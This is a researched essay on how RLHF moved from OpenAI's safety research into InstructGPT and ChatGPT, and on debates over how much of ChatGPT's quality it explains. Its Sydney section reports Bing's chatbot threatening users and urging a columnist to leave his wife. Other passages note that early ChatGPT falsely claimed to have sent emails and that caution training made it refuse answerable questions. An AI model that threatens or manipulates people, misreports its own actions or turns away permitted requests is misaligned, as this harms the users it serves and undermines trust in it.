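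In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei says that after GPT-2 and GPT-3 his group held two beliefs more strongly than most people at OpenAI: that more computing power would keep making models better, and that models would also need alignment. He does not present the first belief as a consequence of the second. If he would have pushed for larger models anyway, the history of GPT-2 and GPT-3 might have been much the same without RLHF, though it might have been quite different without Amodei and his colleagues.

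### Did safety researchers speed up scaling?

Remmelt Ellen argued in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that the GPT models were scaled up so that RLHF could be applied to them. He writes that eight OpenAI researchers, who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists", meaning that they chose to do things that greatly sped up AI and gave flawed safety reasons for them. Ellen says his essay is not a balanced analysis. He wrote it because he thought that Anthropic's staff had already made their case well and that nobody had set out the opposing case.

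Ellen, who takes much of his evidence from Hao, argues that no other company was ready to train language models on this scale, and that OpenAI might have run out of computing power if GPT-2 had not helped to secure Microsoft's investment. Even after GPT-3, Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal by Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, to pool the company's computing power and train one giant model. Meta's leaders turned down researchers who asked for similar resources. Ellen also blames the group for publishing its results. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had co-written OpenAI's January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which gave every competitor a reason to build larger models. The paper may have been meant to make people take safety seriously, but it may also have helped bring about the progress it forecast.

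The argument about Microsoft is plausible, given what Gates had asked for. The claim that nobody else was ready needs more qualification. In the March 2022 interview, eight months before ChatGPT, Amodei named DeepMind's Gopher and Google's LaMDA as models of the same kind as GPT-3. He also mentioned large models in China, South Korea and Israel, and said everyone seemed to have one. Other companies were already building large language models before ChatGPT, although they spent far more on them afterward.

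However, some of them were following OpenAI. Hao reports that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led the early RLHF work on language at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo on the benefits of scaling up language models. This is some of the best evidence for Ellen's view, since a safety researcher was making the case for scaling at OpenAI's main competitor before GPT-3 came out.

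It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without its safety researchers. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* notes that some people see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3. But Ellen acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of transformers at OpenAI, and that Radford, who led the work alongside Amodei, never publicly committed himself to safety. Radford, Sutskever and Altman would still have been at OpenAI and would probably have built something like GPT-3 eventually, but the resistance Amodei met from colleagues suggests it would have been smaller or come later.

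Some people at OpenAI argued in its early days that scaling sooner would be safer. They worried about a hardware overhang, in which AI developers use little of the available computing power for years and then suddenly use much more, causing abrupt and disruptive progress. Christiano thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and guesses that it mattered more than all the extra safety research slower progress would have allowed. Ellen replies that using more chips increases demand, so manufacturers produce more. Early scaling would then reduce the overhang less than its defenders supposed, and might even add to it. Who is right depends largely on how much AI spending increases chip production.

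Christiano nevertheless thinks critics have a stronger case against scaling than against his own method, RLHF. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that the main argument for harm is that people with safety motives helped train language models, not "the RLHF stuff". He did not accept that either kind of work had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, his main opponent in that discussion, thinks RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Yet Habryka also guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased investment in AI more than the step from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to ChatGPT itself.

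If they are right about scaling, the people who developed RLHF may have done more to speed up AI through their other work. GPT-3 was an effect of RLHF research only if the safety team would not have scaled up language models without that research. Amodei's account of how he came to believe in scaling suggests that the team would have scaled up language models anyway.

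## How did RLHF get from a research project into ChatGPT?

RLHF reached ChatGPT through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI's alignment team trained to follow instructions. A group under John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, then used the same method and the InstructGPT data to build a chatbot. OpenAI nearly dropped the chatbot, and its leaders say they didn't expect the response it got.

### The move into production

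By the time Leike took over Christiano's team in 2021, some of its members were already adapting their summarization method for OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 summarization paper, eventually led that effort, which became a separate team. Others kept working on harder research problems, such as training a model to summarize whole books, where a rater can't easily check the result.

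The product work led to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a joint project of the alignment team, names Lowe and Leike as the team leads, and lists Christiano among the primary authors, although he had left more than a year earlier.

GPT-3 was a base model, so customers often had to put several examples before a request to get the kind of answer they wanted. Leike described one case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was guessing at a pattern in web text. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

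### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data. It chose people who did well on a test of handling sensitive prompts and spotting harmful text. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. As in the summarization project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room.

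The team also needed realistic requests. Customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors wrote the first prompts, basing some on uses described in applications for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models. OpenAI trained an early model on the contractors' answers, using SFT alone, and made it available to customers in January 2021. It then collected the prompts that customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, after notifying them that it might use their data for training. The team took no more than 200 prompts from each user, removed personal information from the training prompts and made sure that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

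In about 46% of their prompts, customers asked the model to generate text, such as a short story. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and only 8% were chat. Over 96% of the data was in English.

Training then followed the three stages of the summarization work, each with its own set of prompts.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The team went through these examples 16 times. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting answers it hadn't seen, which is normally a reason to stop. But further passes improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings of its answers.

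2. *The reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four answers contain six pairs and nine answers contain 36. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion. A smaller reward model saved a lot of computing power, and training the largest size could be unstable.

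3. *Reinforcement learning.* The team ran PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts, again with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. This stage needed no new human judgements.

The rankings caused a technical problem. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, and a reward model that saw those pairs as separate examples soon overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular answers instead of what made them good. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. For a prompt x with K ranked answers, training reduced

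−(1/N) · Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where N = K(K − 1)/2

Here y_w is the answer the contractor ranked higher in a pair, y_l is the one ranked lower, and Σ sums over all N pairs. The formula is the average, over those pairs, of the −ln P that developers use for a single comparison.

A more serious problem appeared after the reinforcement learning. The model had become worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance that developers accept in return for a better-behaved model. Making the drift penalty stronger didn't fully solve it and also lowered the reward-model scores. What worked better was to keep training the model on some of GPT-3's original text during the reinforcement learning, so that the full aim became to maximise

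E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) + γ · E[ln π(z)]

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, with the SFT model as π_ref. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data and π(z) is the probability the model assigns to it. A larger γ puts more weight on keeping the model good at predicting ordinary text. With this term, the model beat GPT-3 on one test of common-sense reasoning and its performance dropped less on the others, though it still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

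During training, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a customer asked for something harmful. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what they really cared about, but they left training the model to refuse requests for later. So the method they had developed for safety entered OpenAI's products in a version that favoured usefulness over safety when the two conflicted.

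### What customers gained, and what it cost

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put helpful examples before each request, but the contractors still chose InstructGPT's answer 71% of the time. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best examples, and the team used whichever set had the highest reward-model score.

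The same contractors had supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their personal tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had no part in the training, and these people preferred InstructGPT about as strongly. The preference also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. It is less certain that the public would have agreed, because the people judging the answers hadn't written the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn its early customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees' contacts.

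The 85% figure measures the effect of all the fine-tuning together, since base GPT-3 had gone through neither SFT nor reinforcement learning. It also reflects the use of customers' prompts in training. When the team instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples from each, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. One reason was that the public collections concentrated on tasks with answers a computer could check, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI knew this from its existing commercial service, so some of InstructGPT's quality came from the company's business rather than its alignment research.

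All of this was cheap compared with building GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a million billion calculations per second for a day:

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, predicting text | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the original text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

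"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, reports that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3. It gives no separate figure for the reward model in this comparison. It concludes that, for OpenAI's customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would be more cost-effective than training larger models.

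They also saw the low alignment tax as good for safety. If making a model behave well also makes it less capable, developers will be tempted to use the badly behaved version, and that temptation could become dangerous as models improve. Developers are more likely to adopt a method with a low tax. The argument is sensible, but a low tax would appeal just as much to a company that cared only about sales.

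In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users struggled to bring out. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. It was also still easy to fool. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and noted that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

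### Which version customers used

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API, where they had been in beta for more than a year. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

However, according to a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI had trained the models on the API with a "slightly different" method from the one in the paper, using the same human feedback. VentureBeat, quoting a Scale AI blog post, later gave more detail about two models in the series. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers written by people and on the model's own highly scored answers. The next model, text-davinci-003, was "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model" and came out shortly before ChatGPT.

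Human feedback was improving OpenAI's products well before ChatGPT, but at least one of the main models it offered had learned by imitating good answers, without reinforcement learning. OpenAI sold models trained with and without reinforcement learning, so the difference matters for judging what RLHF itself contributed.

### From web search to chat

Schulman's group arrived at chat through a different project. He told Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. After the first version, it was clear to him that the next should hold a conversation, because people who ask a question usually want to ask another, and the system sometimes needs to ask what they meant.

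The group built its assistant on GPT-3.5, which had finished its initial training in early 2022. The team was excited partly by how well the assistant helped with code. The assistant could also browse the web, but the group gave this feature less attention once they saw how much the model could answer without it. They worked on the assistant for most of the year and let friends and family try it.

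In August, OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4. The company's reinforcement learning effort was still mainly on instruction-following models, because those were what its customers used, and it applied the same methods to GPT-4 first. The results were sometimes amazing and sometimes, in Schulman's word, "unhinged". They excited people at OpenAI so much that they forgot about the chat project for a while. Schulman's group kept working on it and eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data.

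Schulman thinks the chat format made the model better. The people writing and rating answers for the instruction models had a vague task, which he describes as completing a text "in a nice or helpful way". Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so they could give more consistent examples for the chat model, and its personality became more coherent. Its answers about its own limits were also more accurate. Early versions produced false claims of having sent an email or being able to call an Uber. The team wrote roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the training generalized to many other abilities the model lacked.

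In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described slight changes from the way it had collected InstructGPT's data, mostly due to the conversational format:

- For SFT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions from a model while writing. OpenAI added the InstructGPT data after converting it into dialogues.
- For the reward model, trainers chatted with the assistant. OpenAI then picked one of the assistant's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them.
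- For reinforcement learning, it again used PPO, and it repeated the process several times.

In the post, OpenAI did not give the model's size, the number of trainers or the amount of data, so outsiders can't compare the cost of each stage as they can for InstructGPT.

It was more open about the side effects. ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly because of the over-optimization against a reward model that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020. Training the model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

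Unlike InstructGPT, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse inappropriate requests. OpenAI listed RLHF's reductions in harmful and untruthful answers among the safety measures for the launch. RLHF may therefore have helped bring about ChatGPT both by making the assistant more useful and by making OpenAI more willing to release it to the public.

### Why OpenAI released it when it did

OpenAI's official reason for releasing ChatGPT was to learn from it. The company called it a research preview, made it free, asked users to report bad answers and ran a feedback contest offering up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI had long argued for "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually improving systems and learning from the problems each one causes.

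Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Kahn a less orderly account for *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). The first outside testers hadn't liked the chatbot because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data. It nearly cancelled the project, and released the general chatbot to the public almost as a last resort. Brockman doubted that it would work.

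Brockman was speaking two months after an enormous success, so he may have exaggerated how unlikely it had seemed. But there is other evidence that expectations were low. According to a press report that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it. One employee said that those who did know bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people tried it within five days.

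Competition may explain the hurry. Karen Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and wanted to release their own quickly. Anthropic did have an unreleased assistant at the time. If the rumour hastened the launch, the researchers who had left OpenAI over its direction influenced the timing of ChatGPT just by competing with OpenAI, whether or not a good chatbot needed RLHF.

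Kahn also suggests that money may have played a part. OpenAI was raising funds when it launched ChatGPT, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence. The company expected little from ChatGPT, so relying on it to impress investors would have been odd, although a modest success could have helped.

These explanations are compatible. OpenAI had little reason to wait if it wanted user feedback, had an assistant it didn't know what to do with, and feared that a rival would move first. The explanations suggest that the launch date depended more on decisions made in autumn 2022 than on any new research result. The base model had been ready since early that year, and OpenAI had publicly described the training method in January.

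### How much connects the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

The people involved changed gradually. Of the six authors of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), only Leike appears in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's launch post. Nine of InstructGPT's 20 authors do. Some of the main contributors worked on these projects:

| Person | 2017 paper | Summarization (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | ChatGPT (2022) |
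|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dario Amodei | yes | yes | no | no |
| Jan Leike | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Long Ouyang | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ryan Lowe | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Chelsea Voss | no | yes | no | yes |
| John Schulman | no | no | yes | yes |

The launch post lists dozens of people in its acknowledgements, with Schulman first and Leike in the middle, but it doesn't show how much each person did. But Ouyang and Lowe had worked on RLHF for language at OpenAI since at least 2020, so the knowledge of how to make it work did not have to come from published papers.

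Schulman's background was in reinforcement learning, and PPO, which he helped invent, is a general algorithm that is not specific to human feedback. He told Patel that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him to work on language models, and that he redirected his team towards them after GPT-3. His stated reasons for building a chatbot were that question answering works best as a conversation and that people found the chat models easier to use, and he does not present the work as a safety project.

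The training data links the research project to ChatGPT more directly than the staff do. OpenAI included the InstructGPT examples in ChatGPT's training data, and those examples came from contractors whom the alignment team had selected and instructed.

The history of the code is harder to trace. Irving's team had built new infrastructure for language models, so software from the robot and Atari experiments probably contributed little. Schulman recalls that OpenAI used its whole instruction-following "stack" for the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. ChatGPT's developers very likely used much of it too, since they worked at the same company with the same algorithm and some of the same people, but Schulman doesn't say which parts.

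The 2017 paper's main contribution to ChatGPT was the idea of learning a reward model from human comparisons and collecting new comparisons during training. The supervised fine-tuning stage, the ranking of several answers and the penalty for drifting from the starting model all came later. The chat format came from Schulman's group, and the base model came from OpenAI's work on scaling.

ChatGPT depended much more directly on the work OpenAI's teams did between 2018 and 2022 than on the original experiments. Another company could have borrowed the 2017 paper's ideas, but it would still have had to learn how to manage contractors, collect realistic prompts and keep the training stable.

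## How much of ChatGPT's quality came from RLHF?

RLHF probably made ChatGPT's typical answers somewhat better than OpenAI could have made them in 2022 by imitation alone. It may have done more to prevent rare but embarrassing answers, though the evidence for that is weaker. Most of ChatGPT's knowledge came from its base model. OpenAI has not published a comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained without reinforcement learning, so the effect is hard to estimate more precisely.

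### What Habryka and Christiano disagree about

In early 2023, Oliver Habryka wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that it was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

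Habryka was wrong about the base model, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which was considerably more capable than GPT-3. But he could reply that a better base model wasn't enough either. Jan Leike has said that the same basic models were available to developers for almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and they did not attract similar attention.

It is harder to tell how good an assistant OpenAI could have made from GPT-3.5 using SFT. Habryka thought that writing suitable examples would have been much more painful than collecting comparisons. He also thought it would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the model said controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that written examples control a model's behaviour in finer detail than comparisons do, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their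 base models were far weaker. He agreed that SFT works less well than RLHF but didn't think the gap was large.

"Without RLHF" can mean several things. OpenAI could have dropped the reinforcement learning but still had people rate the model's answers, or relied entirely on answers that people wrote. Much of the evidence concerns only the reinforcement learning, so it is of little use for judging how ChatGPT would have turned out if nobody had worked on learning from human judgements.

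### InstructGPT with and without reinforcement learning

InstructGPT offers the most direct comparison, because OpenAI trained versions of the same base model with and without the later stages. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the RLHF model to the supervised baseline about 73% of the time. This is a substantial gap, corresponding to a difference of 1 between the two models' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

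However, the RLHF model also used much more human work, since it was trained on the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers. In the alternative Christiano imagined, that extra labour would have gone into better examples. The 2020 summarization project had not tested this either, because of the cost, so neither project shows how well SFT would have done with an equal budget.

Reinforcement learning did not improve everything. On tasks that required the model to use only the text it was given, the supervised model made up facts less often than the RLHF model. The supervised model also gave the least toxic answers in one of OpenAI's tests, but its answers were often less relevant, so it may have avoided offence by saying very little. RLHF strengthens whatever the raters reward, and at that stage OpenAI was telling its contract raters to put helpfulness first.

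### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 models provide a second comparison. OpenAI used SFT for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003, yet a copy of its documentation in *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023) describes the two as having "similar capabilities". The supervised method, which OpenAI's model index called FeedME, used a model's answers as training examples only if raters had given them 7 out of 7, according to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

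Christiano said that head-to-head comparisons he had seen of the two models on similar tasks showed "real but modest" differences. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested six OpenAI models on 21 language-understanding datasets. It concluded that RLHF made answers more humanlike but made the models worse at some tasks.

The similarity is less surprising given how FeedME works. If the model learns its examples perfectly, then training on its own top-rated answers produces

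π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · P(top rating | x, y)

where π is the model that wrote the answers and P(top rating | x, y) is the chance that a rater gives answer y full marks. RLHF, with its drift penalty, also multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its quality. In the tax example, suppose that raters give full marks to 60% of clear answers and 10% of muddled ones. A model that started out giving each kind half the time would end up giving the clear answer 86% of the time, close to the 88% that RLHF produced with the settings used earlier.

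FeedME wastes information, though, because it discards every answer that doesn't earn full marks, whether slightly flawed or terrible. If no answer to a prompt earns full marks, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A reward model can still learn from a comparison between two mediocre answers.

With text-davinci-002, OpenAI achieved most of text-davinci-003's quality without reinforcement learning. But text-davinci-002 still learned partly from people's ratings of a model's answers, and making that kind of training practical was a large part of the safety researchers' goal. Some of text-davinci-003's advantage may also have come from better data, since it was released later and OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data.

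Outsiders also struggled to tell the two methods apart. The pseudonymous writer Janus published a post that blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002 giving almost the same answer every time, then corrected it after learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model. A similar guess about a chatbot later became central to the dispute over RLHF's value.

### What GPT-4 knew before RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides a cleaner comparison of a model before and after RLHF. OpenAI tested both versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. GPT-4 had learned almost everything it knew for these exams by predicting text, before RLHF.

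These exams suit a base model because choosing among listed answers requires little conversational skill. RLHF helped more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. However, the base model's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, and the match was much worse after RLHF.

The exam results therefore support Christiano on where ChatGPT's knowledge came from, but they don't show how much RLHF improved it as an assistant. Few people would have enjoyed using a chatbot that answered their questions with more questions, even if it could pass a law exam.

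### How far imitation can go

John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, has given the best-informed estimate of what OpenAI could have done without reinforcement learning. Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close", though not with a single round of SFT on human-written answers. It is hard to train a model to fit even very good answers perfectly, because people write things the model might not be able to produce itself. He would have wanted several rounds, with people editing the model's own answers each time. That would have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT but taken real work.

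Schulman was speaking in 2024, after other developers had built many chatbots, so hindsight may have made the task look easier. But he helped invent PPO, so one might expect him to play up its importance. His answer supports Christiano's claim about the result more than the idea that good dialogues alone would have been enough. Schulman said his alternative would look "a bit more like RL", since people would correct the model's behaviour repeatedly instead of supplying examples once.

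In an interview with Chauhan, who hosts a podcast on reinforcement learning, Schulman gave reasons to expect gains from both methods. He said reinforcement learning could give language models a better objective than imitating their training text, but that the quality of the human data often matters more than the details of the algorithm.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little data SFT needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning or human comparisons. People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models, and judged LIMA's equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. Adding 30 examples of longer conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from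 45% to 76%.

LIMA, which was fine-tuned on a small supervised dataset, beat text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's RLHF models. This is weaker evidence for Christiano than it first appears, because the two had different base models. LIMA's base model, LLaMA, had learned from far more text than the original GPT-3, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from the effect of the fine-tuning. LIMA was also less dependable than its average performance suggests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Zhou and colleagues warned that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a bad answer, and they did not consider LIMA as robust as a commercial product.

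Meta's own experience with its next model favours comparisons over written examples. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they stopped collecting examples for SFT after 27,540, because by then the model's answers were often as good as their annotators'. They collected more than a million comparisons instead. One of Christiano's arguments for comparisons in 2015 was that people can often recognize an answer better than any they could write, so a model that only imitates them can't become as good as one trained on their judgments.

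### Learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning

Six months after ChatGPT's release, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that developers could use comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. They took the formula for RLHF's ideal trade-off, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and rearranged it to find the score that would make a particular model ideal:

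r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so c(x) cancels, leaving

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the rater's preferred answer and y_l is the other. Developers can adjust the language model directly so that this formula predicts the raters' choices. This training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to the starting model and lowers that of rejected ones. In the tax example, with β at 0.5, raising the probability of the clear answer from 50% to 88% gives a score difference of 1. The formula then predicts that 73% of people would choose the clear answer, the same share the original reward model predicted.

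Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the result did not show that DPO would work as well for a leading chatbot.

DPO trains on the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF but without reinforcement learning, which suggests that the reinforcement learning is replaceable. But DPO came too late to help OpenAI in 2022, and it was derived from the formula that RLHF researchers were already using. Without RLHF, somebody might have found a simpler way to train on comparisons, but DPO doesn't show that they would have found it in time for ChatGPT.

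More recent research gives reinforcement learning a larger role than these earlier results do. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on card games and navigation tasks, then tested them under different rules. In one navigation test, the starting model's accuracy under the new rules was 80.8%. Further reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while further SFT reduced it to 1.3%, because the model had learned to give directions in only one form. But reinforcement learning worked only after some SFT had taught the model to produce answers in a usable format.

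Those experiments rewarded answers that passed automatic checks for correctness. ChatGPT's rewards came from a model of what people liked, which is easier to fool, and OpenAI used far less computing power on this stage than developers of leading models use today. The newer findings are therefore better evidence for the importance of reinforcement learning today than in November 2022.

### Average answers and rare disasters

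Nearly all these comparisons measure the average quality of a model's answers. Habryka and the pseudonymous writer Gwern argue that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares at least as much about its worst answers. Gwern thinks text-davinci-003's small lead on tame test questions is weak evidence of how profitable each model would be once hostile users started using it.

Suppose two assistants are equally good, except that one says something appalling in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. If raters compare them on 1,000 prompts and the other 999 comparisons split evenly, the safer assistant wins 50.05% of the time. No ordinary test would detect that difference. But if people start a million conversations a day, the worse assistant says something appalling in about 1,000 of them, any of which could make the news.

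In theory, imitation should have trouble with rare cases, because a model that learns from good conversations sees few examples of what to do after a bad turn. Once it makes a mistake, the conversation no longer resembles its training data, so another mistake becomes more likely. A model that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn and never recovers would average about 0.06 bad replies in a three-turn conversation and about 4.2 in a 30-turn one, or roughly 70 times as many in a conversation ten times as long.

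Christiano had raised a version of this objection to imitation in his early blog posts. RLHF helps because the model practises on its own answers and raters can penalize the bad ones. Schulman's repeated rounds of editing would help for the same reason, as the training examples would then include the model's mistakes and their corrections. This is a reason to train on a model's own behaviour, which doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning.

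*Llama 2* has some of the best evidence that the right human feedback can make a model's worst answers rarer without making its typical answers worse. Touvron and colleagues kept the amount of helpfulness training data fixed and added more and more safety data. The model's most unsafe answers became much rarer, while its average helpfulness score stayed the same. The scores came from Meta's own reward models. Because the experiment varied the data and not the training method, it doesn't show that SFT would have failed to do the same.

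### The dispute over Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot seemed to show what happened when a company skipped RLHF. Users discovered that its internal name was Sydney and that it could become hostile, especially in long conversations. It threatened some of them. It told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

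AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that he was surprised at how bad the chatbot's fine-tuning seemed to be. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Bing Chat used a larger base model than ChatGPT and that misaligned behaviour is harder to remove from larger models.

Gwern replied with a guess that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He had several reasons:

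- Sydney often repeated itself, as base models do, and its behaviour got worse over a conversation where ChatGPT would usually recover.
- RLHF is difficult to set up, and Microsoft seemed to be in a great hurry.
- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, had described the safety measures at length. She mentioned fine-tuning and systems for classifying harmful conversations, but not reinforcement learning.

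Habryka took Sydney as evidence against Christiano. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had built Sydney with the next best method after RLHF. Habryka considered the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Christiano accepted that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly but denied that Sydney was the best SFT could do. He pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not repeat themselves as Sydney did. Habryka granted that poor data might be the explanation, but he was sceptical and offered to bet on it. He expected Sydney to still fail in much worse ways than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to solve the problem with more supervised training alone.

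Part of Gwern's guess was right. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it. Microsoft also had more warning than the February headlines suggested. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user in India reported on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune couldn't verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing.

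It is less certain that Bing Chat lacked RLHF. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a chatbot based on an unreleased GPT-4 without training it further, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. In an edit to his comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern wrote that his theory "has now been confirmed". But the passage he quotes has no detail about what kind of training was missing, so Microsoft could have done some RLHF and still needed much more.

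A *New Yorker* article from late 2023, which relied heavily on Microsoft sources, says, however, that the company did use RLHF on its version of GPT-4. Hundreds of workers compared pairs of answers, including answers to borderline requests about sex and children. Gwern couldn't reconcile this with Sydney's behaviour. He suspected that the article got the order of events wrong and that Microsoft did this training after the trouble in February, though he admitted that it might have done RLHF badly before then. On 1 March 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Bing project, said that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This shows that Microsoft was using RLHF within a few weeks of the launch, but not whether it had started before the launch.

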